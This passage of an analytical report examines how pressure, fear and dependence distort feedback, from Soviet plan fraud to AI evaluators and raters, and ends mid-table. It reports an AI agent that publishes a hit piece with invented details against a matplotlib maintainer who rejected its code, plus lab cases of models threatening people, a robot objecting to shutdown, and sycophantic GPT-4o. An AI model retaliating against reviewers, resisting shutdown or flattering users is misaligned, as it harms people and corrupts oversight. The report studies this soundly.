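Pressure can also lead people to conceal success. Suppose a factory has a plan of 100 tractors and could build 120. If it builds all 120, the planners may set next year's plan at 120, and the director will then lose the bonus if one supplier is late. It's safer to build 101 and say nothing about the spare capacity. Economists call this the ratchet effect because each good result raises the next target. Martin Weitzman analysed it in a 1980 paper.

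Even false reports rarely claimed much more than the target, although exceeding the plan paid well and a manager who was inventing the numbers could have claimed 120%. In 16 party cases where the claimed figure is known, the lowest claim was 100% of the plan and the median was 100.9%.

Something similar could happen wherever an organisation turns feedback into quotas. A red-teamer who finds thirty faults in a month might save ten for later if reporting them all would lead her manager to expect thirty every month. An office worker whose AI assistant halves the time she needs for a task might call the assistant mediocre so that her employer doesn't double her workload.

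### Grain reports in the Great Leap Forward

In 1958, Chinese officials competed to report the highest figures during the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign for rapid industrial and agricultural growth. Mao promoted enthusiasts and punished doubters. Between July and September, the highest claimed rice harvest rose from under 25 tonnes per hectare to about 450.

Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016), in *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, compare the grain output that 22 Chinese provinces reported for 1958 with their real output. All 22 exaggerated, from 13% in Jilin to 308% in Shandong. The famine that followed killed, by their estimates, about 4 million people in 1959 and 10 million in 1960. In 1959 China exported more grain than in any other year of the 1950s or 1960s.

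To find out who knew about the famine, Fan and colleagues looked at what each level of government did with the grain it controlled. The central government decided how much grain left each province, while provincial officials decided how much to sell back to the villages. The researchers tested whether each decision responded to the famine's severity, using four measures of severity and provincial data for 1954 to 1966. Provincial officials were already selling more grain back in the worst-hit provinces in 1959. The central government didn't reduce transfers out of those provinces until 1961, and in 1959 it tended to take more from them.

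Fan and colleagues conclude that provincial officials knew about the famine and the central government largely did not. The first claim is better supported than the second, which assumes that Mao would have acted if he had known. Fan and colleagues mention a few reports of shortages that did reach the central government in 1959, and it replied that local officials should find their own solutions. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) offer a rival account in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61*, where they stress that the planning system could not easily collect new information and respond to it. Fan and colleagues answer that procurement followed the harvest in every year from 1954 to 1962 except 1959 and 1960, so the system could adjust.

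Chinese leaders knew the reports were inflated but still didn't correct for it enough. In November 1958 the vice premier in charge of agriculture explicitly allowed for exaggeration and estimated the harvest at 425 million tonnes, or 375 million at worst, when it was actually about 200 million.

More accurate figures may have been available. The head of the national statistics bureau had advised provincial directors to report whatever pleased their leaders, but to keep the real numbers in case the central government later asked for them.

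### Checking reports against night-time light

An outside measure can reveal exaggeration even if nobody admits it. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compared countries' official economic growth with the light satellites recorded at night. Places get brighter as their economies grow, and a government can't easily fake the light. The data covered 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary.

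For the same increase in night-time light, autocracies reported more economic growth than democracies. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%, so that true growth of 2% becomes 2.7% in the official figures. The gap remained after he accounted for many differences in economic structure and development, which makes it less likely that autocratic economies just produce less light for the same growth. The gap was also larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate or faced weaker checks.

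Martinez told the Harris School of Public Policy (2022) that the exaggeration was concentrated in public investment and government consumption, which no third party can verify. Governments avoided inflating their trade figures, which outsiders can check. Elected governments are also tempted to exaggerate. Chan, who also used night-time light, finds that when democracies overstate growth by 1%, voting intentions for the governing party later rise by about 0.5%.

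### How far AI evaluators resemble Soviet managers

The obvious objection to this comparison is that Soviet managers reported on their own output, whereas AI evaluators mostly judge a system that someone else built. A director's bonus depended on the number he reported, while raters are often paid the same whatever score they give. The director also knew roughly how many tanks he had, but a rater may have no firm opinion to hide. Soviet managers also risked being sent to a labour camp, a far harsher penalty than an AI company can impose.

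The closest counterpart to the director is a product team that tests its own model and reports to executives who have already announced a launch date. Most evaluators are more like the people around the director, such as the buyer who signed for missing potatoes or the workers who knew the prize was undeserved. Buyers like this one vouched for other people's output because their own success depended on it. A company that has rebuilt its customer service around an AI system is in a similar position when a regulator asks how well the system works, and so are auditors paid by the firms they audit.

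The lesson about confirmation therefore still applies. Five favourable reports may provide little more evidence than one if all five evaluators need the system to succeed. Nove's mistake is also relevant, because fear and dependence can grow or fade whoever built the system.

The Soviet record also suggests that harsh penalties don't make people report honestly. The state occasionally imposed the death penalty for *pripiski*, but it caught few offenders and usually forgave those it caught. Harrison cites experiments in which monitoring deterred some dishonesty but also weakened people's inclination to be honest. If a developer threatens to dismiss raters for inaccurate scores, they may give the scores they think it expects, like Prendergast's yes-men.

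Strong incentives are also a problem outside dictatorships. In a 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers survey that Harrison reports, 6.6% of firms whose senior executives had no performance-related pay had experienced accounting fraud, compared with 15.5% of firms where such pay made up more than half of their total pay. These firms may have differed in other ways, so the survey doesn't prove that the incentives caused the fraud.

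The Soviet percentages can't tell us how inflated an AI rating might be, because a fraud worth 22% of the plan reflects how far a manager was from the target. False reports about AI may also not come to light in the same way. Missing meat eventually left people short of food, but a fault that an AI system shows only in rare circumstances could stay hidden for years. On the other hand, an evaluator with access to the same version of a system can often repeat a colleague's test, while nobody could go back and measure a falsely reported potato harvest.

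### Warning signs in a reporting chain

| Warning sign | Historical case | Possible equivalent in AI feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Results cluster just above a target | The median false Soviet claim was 100.9% of the plan | Many models narrowly pass the score needed for release |
| Each report beats the last record | Rice yields in 1958 | Teams compete to report the biggest gains from an AI tool |
| Work is suddenly complete at the deadline | Cheliabinsk finished over half of its 1960 housing plan in December | Testers close dozens of open faults the day before launch |
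| Success lacks its usual effects | Record meat deliveries but no meat on tables | Satisfaction scores rise while customers keep asking for a human |
| The best figures are the hardest to check | Government spending in autocracies | Staff praise a system's "judgement" but report ordinary error rates |
| Everyone who confirms a result benefits from it | The potato receipts | The only referees are customers who can't easily switch |
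| People's actions contradict their reports | Provinces reported good harvests while selling grain back to hungry villages | Nurses rate an AI system highly but recheck everything it writes |

Most of these signs can have innocent causes. For instance, teams work harder before a deadline, and a developer may stop improving a model once it passes. Contradictory actions are harder to explain innocently, and an organiser can often observe them without asking anyone to criticise the system.

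## Checking whether evaluators fear the AI system itself

People who judge an AI system may fear its owner, as Soviet managers feared ministers, planners and prosecutors, but the system itself could also make them hold back. If the owner made a believable promise not to punish anyone for criticism, evaluators who feared only the owner would speak freely. Others might still hesitate because the system will decide how much work they get next week, or because it feels rude to criticise a chatbot while talking to it.

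### Politeness to computers

Psychologists have tested politeness most directly. People tend to give a kinder answer when someone asks about his own work than when a third party asks. Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), in *Are people polite to computers?*, tested whether people do the same when a computer asks about itself. Each student worked through a lesson on American culture on a desktop computer and took a test. The computer then displayed the results and praised its own teaching, with comments such as "this computer performed extremely well", so the polite answer was obvious. Ten students rated the computer on the computer itself, ten on an identical one in another room, and ten on paper.

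Students who stayed at the same machine rated it 5.6 on average, while those who moved to the other room rated it 4.5. The answers on the same machine also varied less, as they would if students were all giving the expected compliment. A second experiment, with 30 people and a computer that spoke, produced the same pattern. The computer had no power over the students, so fear can't explain the gap.

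In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) repeated the comparison between the two machines with 132 people, following the original scripts. This time both groups gave an average of 5.7. The original gap, roughly calculated from the published figures, was about 1.6 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers differ). Heyselaar's results are hard to reconcile with a gap above about 0.3, so the new experiment could have missed a slight politeness effect, but not one as large as the original.

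Heyselaar's explanation is that people treat computers socially only while the technology is new. Chance may have played a part, since each group had only ten students. Heyselaar also suggests that the students may have been polite on both machines because people now assume all computers are connected. If so, a developer can't get franker answers about a chatbot just by moving the questions to a separate web page, because some users will assume the chatbot can read the page.

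Studies of other devices have had mixed results. *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply* describes 25 people who tried handheld computers and a smartphone. They listed fewer likes and more dislikes when the device was present, which is the opposite of politeness. Later experiments with smartphones, websites and virtual characters have mostly found weak effects or none.

Chatbots might revive the effect because they are newer and hold conversations. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts this but doesn't test it. The closest measurement comes from an experiment that Hu and colleagues ran with 1,684 people in mid-2024, summarised in *No Universal Courtesy* (2026). Users became less polite to an AI system during a session, and did so faster than people talking to other people. Human-like avatars slowed the decline. Hu and colleagues measured how politely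 people wrote, not how they rated the system, so the result is only a hint that ratings might be gentler early in a session.

People also limit their politeness to a machine when they know it is one. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people deferred to an interviewer and tried to appease it more when they thought it was a human than when they thought it was a computer.

In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interaction partners from switching the robot off?* (Horstmann et al., 2018), people talked to a small humanoid robot and were then given the choice of switching it off. They were more likely to leave it on if it objected. They may have felt sorry for it or worried about making a mistake, so the experiment isn't evidence that they feared the robot. But it does suggest that testers deciding whether to stop a system should not have to argue with it first.

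### When an AI system asks about AI

These questions now matter in practice because companies use AI systems to interview people about AI. Anthropic's *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (2025) describes a trial in which its model Claude interviewed 1,250 working people for 10 to 15 minutes each. In an accompanying survey, 86% of the general workforce group said AI saved them time, and 65% were satisfied with its role in their work.

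Many interviewees voiced concerns about AI. 55% of the general group expressed anxiety about what AI would do to their future, and trust and reliability problems were the main barrier to using AI in 79% of the interviews with scientists. But the published method has no comparison group with human interviewers, so nobody can tell how much people softened their criticism for Claude.

About 65% of the interviewees said that AI mainly helped them with tasks rather than doing the tasks for them, but in Anthropic's separate analysis of real conversations with Claude, only 47% of tasks were of the helping kind. Anthropic lists several possible reasons for the gap, including differences between the two groups of people. If the interviewees did distort their answers, they probably did so to make themselves look better rather than to make Claude look better.

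Anthropic later used this method with about 81,000 people and, according to *What 81,000 People Want from AI*, removed identifying details from the answers before its researchers analysed them. That protects people from embarrassment in front of the researchers, but it wouldn't reassure someone wary of Claude, because she has already given Claude her answers. A company could measure the problem by repeating the 1999 experiment on a larger scale, randomly assigning half of the interviewees to talk to the AI system and the rest to a person.

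### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free charting library for the programming language Python. People download it about 130 million times a month. Maintainers decide which outside changes to accept, and they had received a surge of poor ones from AI tools. The matplotlib project had therefore started requiring that a human who understood the change be involved in any new code.

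On 11 February 2026 Shambaugh closed a proposal from an account called MJ Rathbun. The account's website identified it as an AI agent running on OpenClaw, free software that lets people leave an agent working on their own computers with little supervision. The proposal was meant to speed up a small piece of code, a task the maintainers had set aside so that human newcomers could learn how to contribute.

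The agent responded by publishing an article of about 1,100 words, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", and posted a link to it beneath the rejected proposal. Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent had looked through his past contributions and searched the internet for his personal information. In the article, the agent accused him of prejudice, insecurity and fear of competition, and presented invented details as facts. Mossdorf reported in *WTF*, an article for the news site heise, that the agent complained that its own 36% speed gain was unwelcome while Shambaugh's 25% gain was fine. In a second post, the agent listed lessons it had drawn from the episode, including "Fight back".

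The agent published an apology the next day and said it would read projects' guidelines more carefully. It then kept submitting code to other projects. After further discussion, the maintainers decided that the proposed change was too fragile to be worth making, regardless of who wrote it.

Six days after the attack, the person who had set up the agent came forward anonymously. The operator called the project a social experiment and claimed to have supervised it very little, usually in messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its code, the operator usually told it to reply without asking. The operator denied ordering the article or reading it before publication. After the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it only "you should act more professional" and left it running.

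The operator also released the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and not let humans or AI bully it. OpenClaw agents can edit this file themselves, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

Nobody can verify this account. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack article without instructions, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. His main evidence is a log showing the account was active day and night for 59 hours. He found that the article appeared eight hours in. No human was typing for all of that time, but someone could have steered the agent during the hour or two that mattered. Willison (2026), a programmer who covered the case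 on his blog, thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this unprompted, but noted that an operator could easily have told it to.

If the operator ordered the attack, it was ordinary harassment with a new tool, and a reviewer who fears another attack is afraid of the people who might order it. If the operator didn't order it, a reviewer can't protect himself by staying on good terms with anyone, because no person decided to attack him. AI models have also threatened people in laboratory tests, though in contrived situations.

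### What reviewers did afterwards

Shambaugh didn't back down. A month later, he said in Weiss's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* (2026) that he was "never fearful at all" and was more enthusiastic about being a maintainer than before. He has since asked the operator to shut the agent down, and it has stopped posting on GitHub, where matplotlib's developers work.

Shambaugh was an unusually well-prepared target. He knew the writer was probably software, so he didn't imagine an enraged stranger coming to his house. He had already removed his personal details from commercial databases, and he had time to write a public reply the same day. Another reviewer might have none of these advantages. Shambaugh thinks the attack would have worked against "the right person".

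The agent's article persuaded some readers. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where someone had linked to its article rather than his own account. Even a reviewer who isn't afraid of software could reasonably worry that an article like this would harm her reputation.

Some people may have become more careful. One online commenter praised Shambaugh's calm reply to the agent and expected to reply the same way, for fear that this agent or others might become more malicious. This is a clear example of someone planning to soften a judgement because of an AI system, but it is one person's prediction. Shambaugh, by contrast, wrote his calm reply mostly for future agents that might read the page, to show them how to behave.

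The AI Incident Database lists open-source maintainers in general among those the incident allegedly harmed. To check whether they now treat agents more gently, a researcher could compare how often they rejected agents' code, and how bluntly they explained why, before and after February 2026. Rejection rates alone could mislead. In *Proposal to strengthen SciPy AI policy*, developers of another scientific library debate whether to stop first-time contributors from writing code with AI, and one argument is that reviewers have little time. A project with such a rule would reject more AI-written code even if its reviewers had become nervous about agents.

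The case is also an imperfect example of an evaluator under pressure, because Shambaugh rejected the code under a rule about who could contribute, rather than testing it and finding it bad. Rules like this may protect reviewers, who don't have to defend a personal opinion, but they produce less information about the quality of the system's work.

### When software decides who gets work

Many more people have a practical reason to be careful around software that manages their jobs. Ride-hailing and delivery companies use such software to offer work, set pay and suspend accounts, a practice researchers call algorithmic management. A driver who criticises the software may also depend on it for income.

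In *Pacifying the algorithm*, Bucher, Schou and Waldkirch (2021) studied comments that freelancers on a digital work platform had posted in an online community. The freelancers described keeping a low profile, controlling their emotions and undervaluing their own work to avoid being penalised by the platform's software, though they often had to guess what it would penalise. This suggests that people adapt to a system when they can't see how it works, even if they don't know whether it would punish them. But freelancers who post online may be more worried than those who don't, and drivers and couriers may behave differently. The study also doesn't measure how many complaints people withheld, or whether they rated the software too favourably.

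Fear of an AI system can spread even if the system never retaliates. Suppose ten couriers complain on Monday about how an app assigns orders, and the app ignores complaints when it assigns them. About five of the couriers will probably earn less than usual on Tuesday by chance. They may conclude that the app punished them and warn their friends, while the others have nothing to report.

The couriers could also be right to fear the app even if nobody meant it to punish complaints. If the app offers fewer orders to people who are slow to accept them, a courier who spends twenty minutes typing a complaint may lose work. A manager might sincerely promise that complaints have no consequences and be wrong. The company could check by comparing the later earnings of couriers who complained with those of similar couriers who didn't. It would need to use complaints made before the fear took hold, because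 later ones might come only from couriers who felt safe enough to complain.

This example also shows why fear of a system is hard to separate from fear of its owner. The company chose the app's rules and can change them, so a courier who fears the app has good reason to blame the company. But rules on retaliation are usually meant to protect against a vindictive manager, and that protection won't help him if no manager was involved.

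### What more capable systems might change

There is little evidence so far that people give AI systems higher ratings because they fear them. The controlled experiments studied politeness rather than fear, and the larger, more recent test on desktop computers found no politeness effect. The best-known attack by an AI agent on a reviewer did not frighten him. Predictions that evaluators will fear more capable systems are therefore conjecture, though some of the reasoning behind them is plausible.

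An agent can already search for a person's history and publish an article about her at almost no cost. Better agents would make fewer factual mistakes and might find something she wants to keep private. They could also affect her through other systems. Shambaugh wondered what would happen if a future employer asked a chatbot to assess him and it found the article. An evaluator with that worry fears a system other than the one she is judging.

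People may become less nervous about agents as they get used to them, just as, if Heyselaar is right, they stopped being polite to desktop computers. But nothing bad happened to people who were rude to a desktop computer, so they had no reason to stay polite. People who see colleagues lose work or suffer public attacks after criticising a system would have a reason to stay cautious, and experience would make them more so.

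How much evaluators fear an AI system will probably depend more on what its owners allow it to do than on how intelligent it becomes. A simple scheduling program that controls evaluators' shifts can do them real harm, while a very capable model that can't identify them has little means of retaliating.

### Questions to put to evaluators

Asking evaluators whether they are afraid of an AI system may not reveal much, because a frightened person has a reason to say no. Factual questions about what the system can do are easier for them to answer. A human should ask these questions away from the system, and someone who knows how the system works should check the answers.

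| Ask the evaluator | Check |
|---|---|
| Does the system know who you are? | Whether it receives names, account details or earlier messages that could identify her |
| Can it see what you say about it? | Whether ratings and comments reach the system, directly or through later training |
| Will it remember you next time? | What it stores between sessions, and who can delete it |
| Could it affect your pay, your work or your account? | Which decisions it makes or influences, including indirectly |
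| Could it contact other people or publish something about you? | Whether it has access to email, websites or social media |
| Might other AI systems read your report? | Whether the report will be public, and whether it will carry her name |
| If it treated you worse, how would you know, and who could put it right? | Whether there are records of its decisions and a person with the power to reverse them |
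| Would you describe it differently to a friend? | Whether evaluators give lower ratings when a human asks |

If an evaluator wrongly thinks that a chatbot will store her criticism, the organiser can show her how the system works. If she is right, reassuring her would be misleading. Before asking what she thinks, the organiser should then remove the system's power over her, or at least prevent the system from linking her judgement to her.

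## Checking whether evaluators depend on the AI system

Some evaluators may be unwilling to criticise an AI system, even one with no power to harm them, because they need it for company, income or work. Institutions can also depend on a system, especially after basing thousands of decisions on its output.

Dependence is easier to check for than fear because much of it leaves records, such as contracts and hours of use. Its effect on feedback is harder to predict. People who need a system often sincerely think well of it, and some kinds of dependence make a system look worse than it is.

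### Attachment to GPT-4o

OpenAI's GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, as Wu calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), which gave people time to build habits and friendships around it. During that period, OpenAI briefly released an update, which it withdrew in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, and the users who tried the update liked it.

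Those users probably hadn't had time to grow attached to the update. People can like a system that is bad for them without depending on it, so high ratings alone are a poor sign of attachment. OpenAI's first statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with users who come to regret what they liked, but an attached user may stay satisfied for years.

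People's reactions when a company takes the system away are a better sign of dependence. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. People protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI gave paying users the old model back. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a friend or companion, and 13% described relying on it for things like creative work.

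We can't infer from these percentages how many ChatGPT users were attached to GPT-4o. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and more than half fitted none of Lai's categories. The protesters were also writing publicly to get the model restored, which gave them a reason to describe its loss in the strongest terms, whatever they privately felt, and to be too harsh about its replacement.

The protesters also had reasons other than attachment. Wu studied 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that people also argued about whether the replacement was adequate and whether OpenAI had acted reasonably. From September 2025, ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of an emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen, so some people who thought they were judging GPT-4o may have been judging another model.

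Many protesters complained that newer models had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this by sending the same scripted messages to GPT-4o and two newer models in 14 emotionally difficult conversations and having an AI judge score the 2,100 replies. Average empathy scores ranged only from 8.73 to 8.83 out of ten, but the models differed in how well they recognised danger. In a conversation where a minor disclosed self-harm, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for crisis detection in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. GPT-5-mini did somewhat worse at avoiding unsafe advice.

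The protesters may still have noticed a real change. Empathy scores so near the top of the scale make differences hard to detect, and GPT-5-mini is smaller than the GPT-5 model that replaced GPT-4o. But a user who loved GPT-4o could describe its warmth accurately without knowing how it answered a child in danger.

When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that feedback from the users who had wanted it back had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. A small group with an unusually strong stake therefore influenced models that far more people went on to use.

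### High ratings for worrying conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs that conversations with Anthropic's Claude might leave people less in charge of their own lives. They used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A conversation counted as worrying if it could give the user false beliefs, or if the user handed over moral judgements or important personal decisions to Claude. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, involving false beliefs, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. Worrying conversations were more common where users showed stronger attachment to Claude or relied on it more.

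The researchers also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe signs of any of the three problems received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings were still above average where users appeared to have actually adopted false beliefs, but they were well below average where users had acted against their own values or accepted moral judgements that weren't really theirs. The researchers identified many of those last cases because users expressed regret. Some had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and then said things like "it wasn't me".

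People can give a harmful conversation a low rating once they recognise the harm. But someone whom an AI system has convinced of an imaginary conspiracy thinks the conversation helped her, so she gives it an honest thumbs-up. Training on such ratings may strengthen the behaviour that produced them.

The evidence on attachment is indirect, because the researchers compared kinds of conversation rather than attached and unattached users. They also couldn't tell how the same person would have rated a more cautious answer, and people who rate conversations may not be typical users. Still, two of the four authors work at Anthropic and the result reflects badly on its product, so a wish to please their employer is unlikely to explain it.

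### Raters who need the next contract

Paid raters often depend on a developer for income through a contractor. Google doesn't publish how many of these workers it uses, but The Nation (2025) quotes an estimate of up to 12,000 AI workers at seven to ten contractors. One contractor, GlobalLogic, assigns workers to projects that include Gemini.

Much of what journalists have documented is poor working conditions rather than pressure on ratings. Varsha Bansal's investigation for the Guardian ran under a headline describing Google's raters as "overworked, underpaid" (reproduced in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, 2025). An overworked rater may make an honest error, such as skimming an answer and missing a mistake. Low pay, however, makes raters more vulnerable to pressure because they can less afford to lose the work.

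Direct evidence about people who compare AI answers is also limited, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) acknowledges. The paper reviews evidence of precarious contracts, high daily volumes and pressure to keep working while distressed, but most of it comes from content moderation and safety labelling, where people look at violent or abusive material. The paper doesn't claim that strain has changed the ratings behind any particular model.

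An investigator documenting pressure on ratings would have to find a link between a rater's answers and her job prospects. A contractor might drop raters who often disagree with a reviewer, or set a quota so high that nobody has time to explain an unusual score. Such rules push raters toward the answer they think the reviewer expects, as in Prendergast's model of yes-men, which isn't necessarily the one most favourable to the developer. For instance, neither choice flatters the developer when a rater compares two answers from its own models. She may still be too timid to contradict the popular view, whether that means defending a good answer or criticising a bad one.

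*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset of human ratings, used annotators from two vendors. One of them, Translated, lets annotators appeal bad reviews and disciplinary decisions. It also limits new sign-ups so that annotators don't have to compete too hard for work. These policies should make it less risky to give an honest rating that a reviewer dislikes, if annotators sometimes win their appeals.

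### Developers who won't work without AI

People who give feedback on AI they use at work can be badly wrong about how much it helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 16 programmers working on software projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI for each one. Afterwards, the programmers estimated that AI had cut their working time by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

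The programmers' mistake looks like an honest error, and the study gives little reason to blame dependence for it. The researchers also asked experts to predict the result. Economists expected AI to cut the time by 39%, and machine learning experts expected 38%. Both groups were further off than the programmers, although they didn't need AI for any of the tasks. AI tools have improved a great deal since early 2025, so the 19% slowdown can't be used to judge their effect now.

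Dependence did cause problems when METR, where Becker and colleagues work, repeated the experiment with 57 programmers starting in August 2025. In February, METR (2026) reported that an increasing share of programmers said they would not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks they had to do without AI. Another avoided offering tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

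This kind of dependence makes AI look less useful than it is. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take four hours by hand. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it cuts her total work from 40 hours to 30. But if she keeps the five tasks where AI helps out of the experiment, the experiment will show no time savings.

The follow-up found that tasks took 18% less time with AI for programmers who had taken part in the first study, and 4% less for new recruits. Both estimates were also consistent with no effect. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, but considers the data very weak evidence of their size. It had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Refusing to take part therefore doesn't prove that someone depends on AI, and an organiser should ask people why they refused.

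A survey avoids some of these problems because nobody has to give up AI to answer it. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The typical answers were that AI tripled the speed of the work but multiplied its value by only 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. The 2025 study may have taught them to be cautious, or they may have relied too heavily on its result. METR also has a reputation at stake, because it is known for showing that people overestimate AI.

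The survey also tried to measure dependence directly, by asking how much money people would give up to keep AI tools for a month. The median answer was equivalent to 29% of salary. METR treats this as weak evidence, since an AI model estimated the salaries and some people named sums above their entire pay. Respondents also never had to pay anything. METR suggests taking away some people's access for a month next time, which should make respondents think harder about their answers.

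### Employers who score staff on AI use

Some employers give staff another reason to speak well of AI. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the online-shopping company Shopify, told employees that their performance reviews would include questions about AI use. Under a rule like this, an employee who finds the tools useless still has a reason to use them and to report that they help.

Some evidence suggests that people exaggerate their use of AI. In a 2025 survey by the recruitment firm Howdy.com, about one in six American workers said they sometimes pretended to use it. A single commercial poll can't establish how common this is, and it doesn't show how many of those workers had targets to meet.

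Usage figures can be misleading even when they are accurate. An employee with a target of ten prompts a day can meet it by asking an AI assistant to summarise emails she has already read. The company's records will show that she used the assistant ten times, and a manager may take this as proof that she finds it valuable. To check, the company could drop the target for some teams and see whether they keep using the assistant.

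### The Post Office and Horizon

The Horizon scandal at the UK Post Office shows how an institution can come to depend on a system too heavily to accept that it has faults. From 1999 the Post Office kept its branches' accounts on Horizon, which was ordinary accounting software from Fujitsu rather than AI. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most of the branches, and the Post Office held them responsible for shortfalls. When Horizon showed that money was missing, many of them rang the helpline. Several later testified that staff had told them nobody else was having problems.

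Many sub-postmasters then signed accounts they believed were wrong, because otherwise they couldn't carry on trading. The Post Office used these distorted reports to charge people with false accounting. Prosecutors brought cases against more than 900 sub-postmasters between 1999 and 2015, and the Post Office brought most of them. In some cases it dropped a charge of theft on condition that the defendant didn't blame Horizon.

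By 2010 the Post Office had a lot to lose by admitting a fault in Horizon. In August that year Rod Ismay, a senior accounting manager, advised against an independent review of the system in an internal report. He warned that if the Post Office seemed to doubt Horizon, it would have to halt all its prosecutions and people might question past convictions. Later that year, staff from the Post Office and Fujitsu discussed a bug that had affected about 60 branches. They warned in their notes that publicity could affect court cases in which sub-postmasters were disputing Horizon's figures.

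In 2019 the High Court found that faults in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. The judge compared the Post Office's denials to insisting that the earth is flat. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more in 2024.

Dependence explains only part of the scandal. English courts also presumed that computers worked properly unless someone produced evidence otherwise, and sub-postmasters had little means of getting any. The Post Office rightly noted that a sub-postmaster who had stolen money would also blame Horizon, but it ignored its own interest in defending the software. A benefits office that has used an AI system for years could make the same mistake, because any newly discovered fault would cast doubt on its earlier decisions.

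### People who hide how much they use AI

People who rely on AI don't always want others to know. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 US freelancers with experience in data annotation or similar work to identify objects in blurred photographs. For each of 50 images, workers chose one of 16 categories and then saw an AI recommendation. If it differed from their answer, they could switch. The AI was right 85% of the time, and no worker exceeded that accuracy without help.

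Each worker earned $10 and had a chance of getting a second job that paid $20. That chance depended partly on a score from a human resources specialist. The specialist would see every worker's accuracy and, for a randomly chosen group, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Almog told all the workers that the specialist had instructions to judge only how accurate each worker was likely to be if they repeated the task with AI help.

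| | AI use hidden | AI use visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed | 64% | 56% |
| Final answers correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers whose AI use was visible made their results worse to look less reliant on AI. Almog told some of them that the specialist already knew they had strong records, but this made no difference.

Their worry seems to have been justified. Almog asked some of the rehired workers to score other workers' records. They were more likely to be paired with someone they had scored highly, and were paid according to their partner's accuracy. An extra percentage point of accuracy raised a record's score by about one point out of 100, while an extra percentage point of AI use lowered it by 0.36 points. Following the AI three more times lowered a worker's score slightly more than getting one image wrong.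 These evaluators were fellow workers, so we can't tell from their scores how the specialist or an ordinary manager would react.

The experiment is also evidence about livelihood, because the participants label data for money. They submitted less accurate labels when someone who could influence their next job could see how they had worked. Money may not be necessary for this effect, though. In a companion study, Almog found that people followed AI less when others could see them doing so, even if this didn't affect their pay.

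Almog measured how people used AI rather than what they said about it, but the same worry could easily affect feedback. Almog cites a university survey in which people under-reported their AI use, and a study in which doctors thought less of the clinical skills of colleagues who relied on generative AI. A doctor who wants her colleagues' respect might therefore play down how much a diagnostic system helps her. A programmer might exaggerate her AI use to an employer who sets targets for it, and hide it from a client who is paying for her own judgement.

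### Listing an evaluator's stakes

An organiser can list these pressures before collecting any feedback:

1. Write down what each evaluator would lose if the system disappeared tomorrow. Include income, time, companionship and past decisions that she would have to defend.
2. Ask what she would gain or lose by giving a good report and by giving a bad one. Some people, such as raters on a short contract, need to please a reviewer more than they need the system to look good.
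3. Check the answers against contracts, appraisal rules and records of use. People may not realise how much they rely on a system until they have to work without it.
4. Note who will see the feedback, since the same person may tilt it one way for her employer and the other way for a client.
5. Write down the likely direction of bias for each stake. If two stakes pull in opposite directions, record both, because they won't necessarily cancel out.
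6. Find out who refused to take part, which tasks they held back, and why.
7. Make the same list for whoever will read the feedback and decide what to do about it.

An evaluator's stake in the outcome is a reason to look for further evidence rather than discard their report. The sub-postmasters had a strong interest in blaming the Horizon accounting software, and many of them were right.

| Evaluator | What is at stake | Likely direction of bias |
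|---|---|---|
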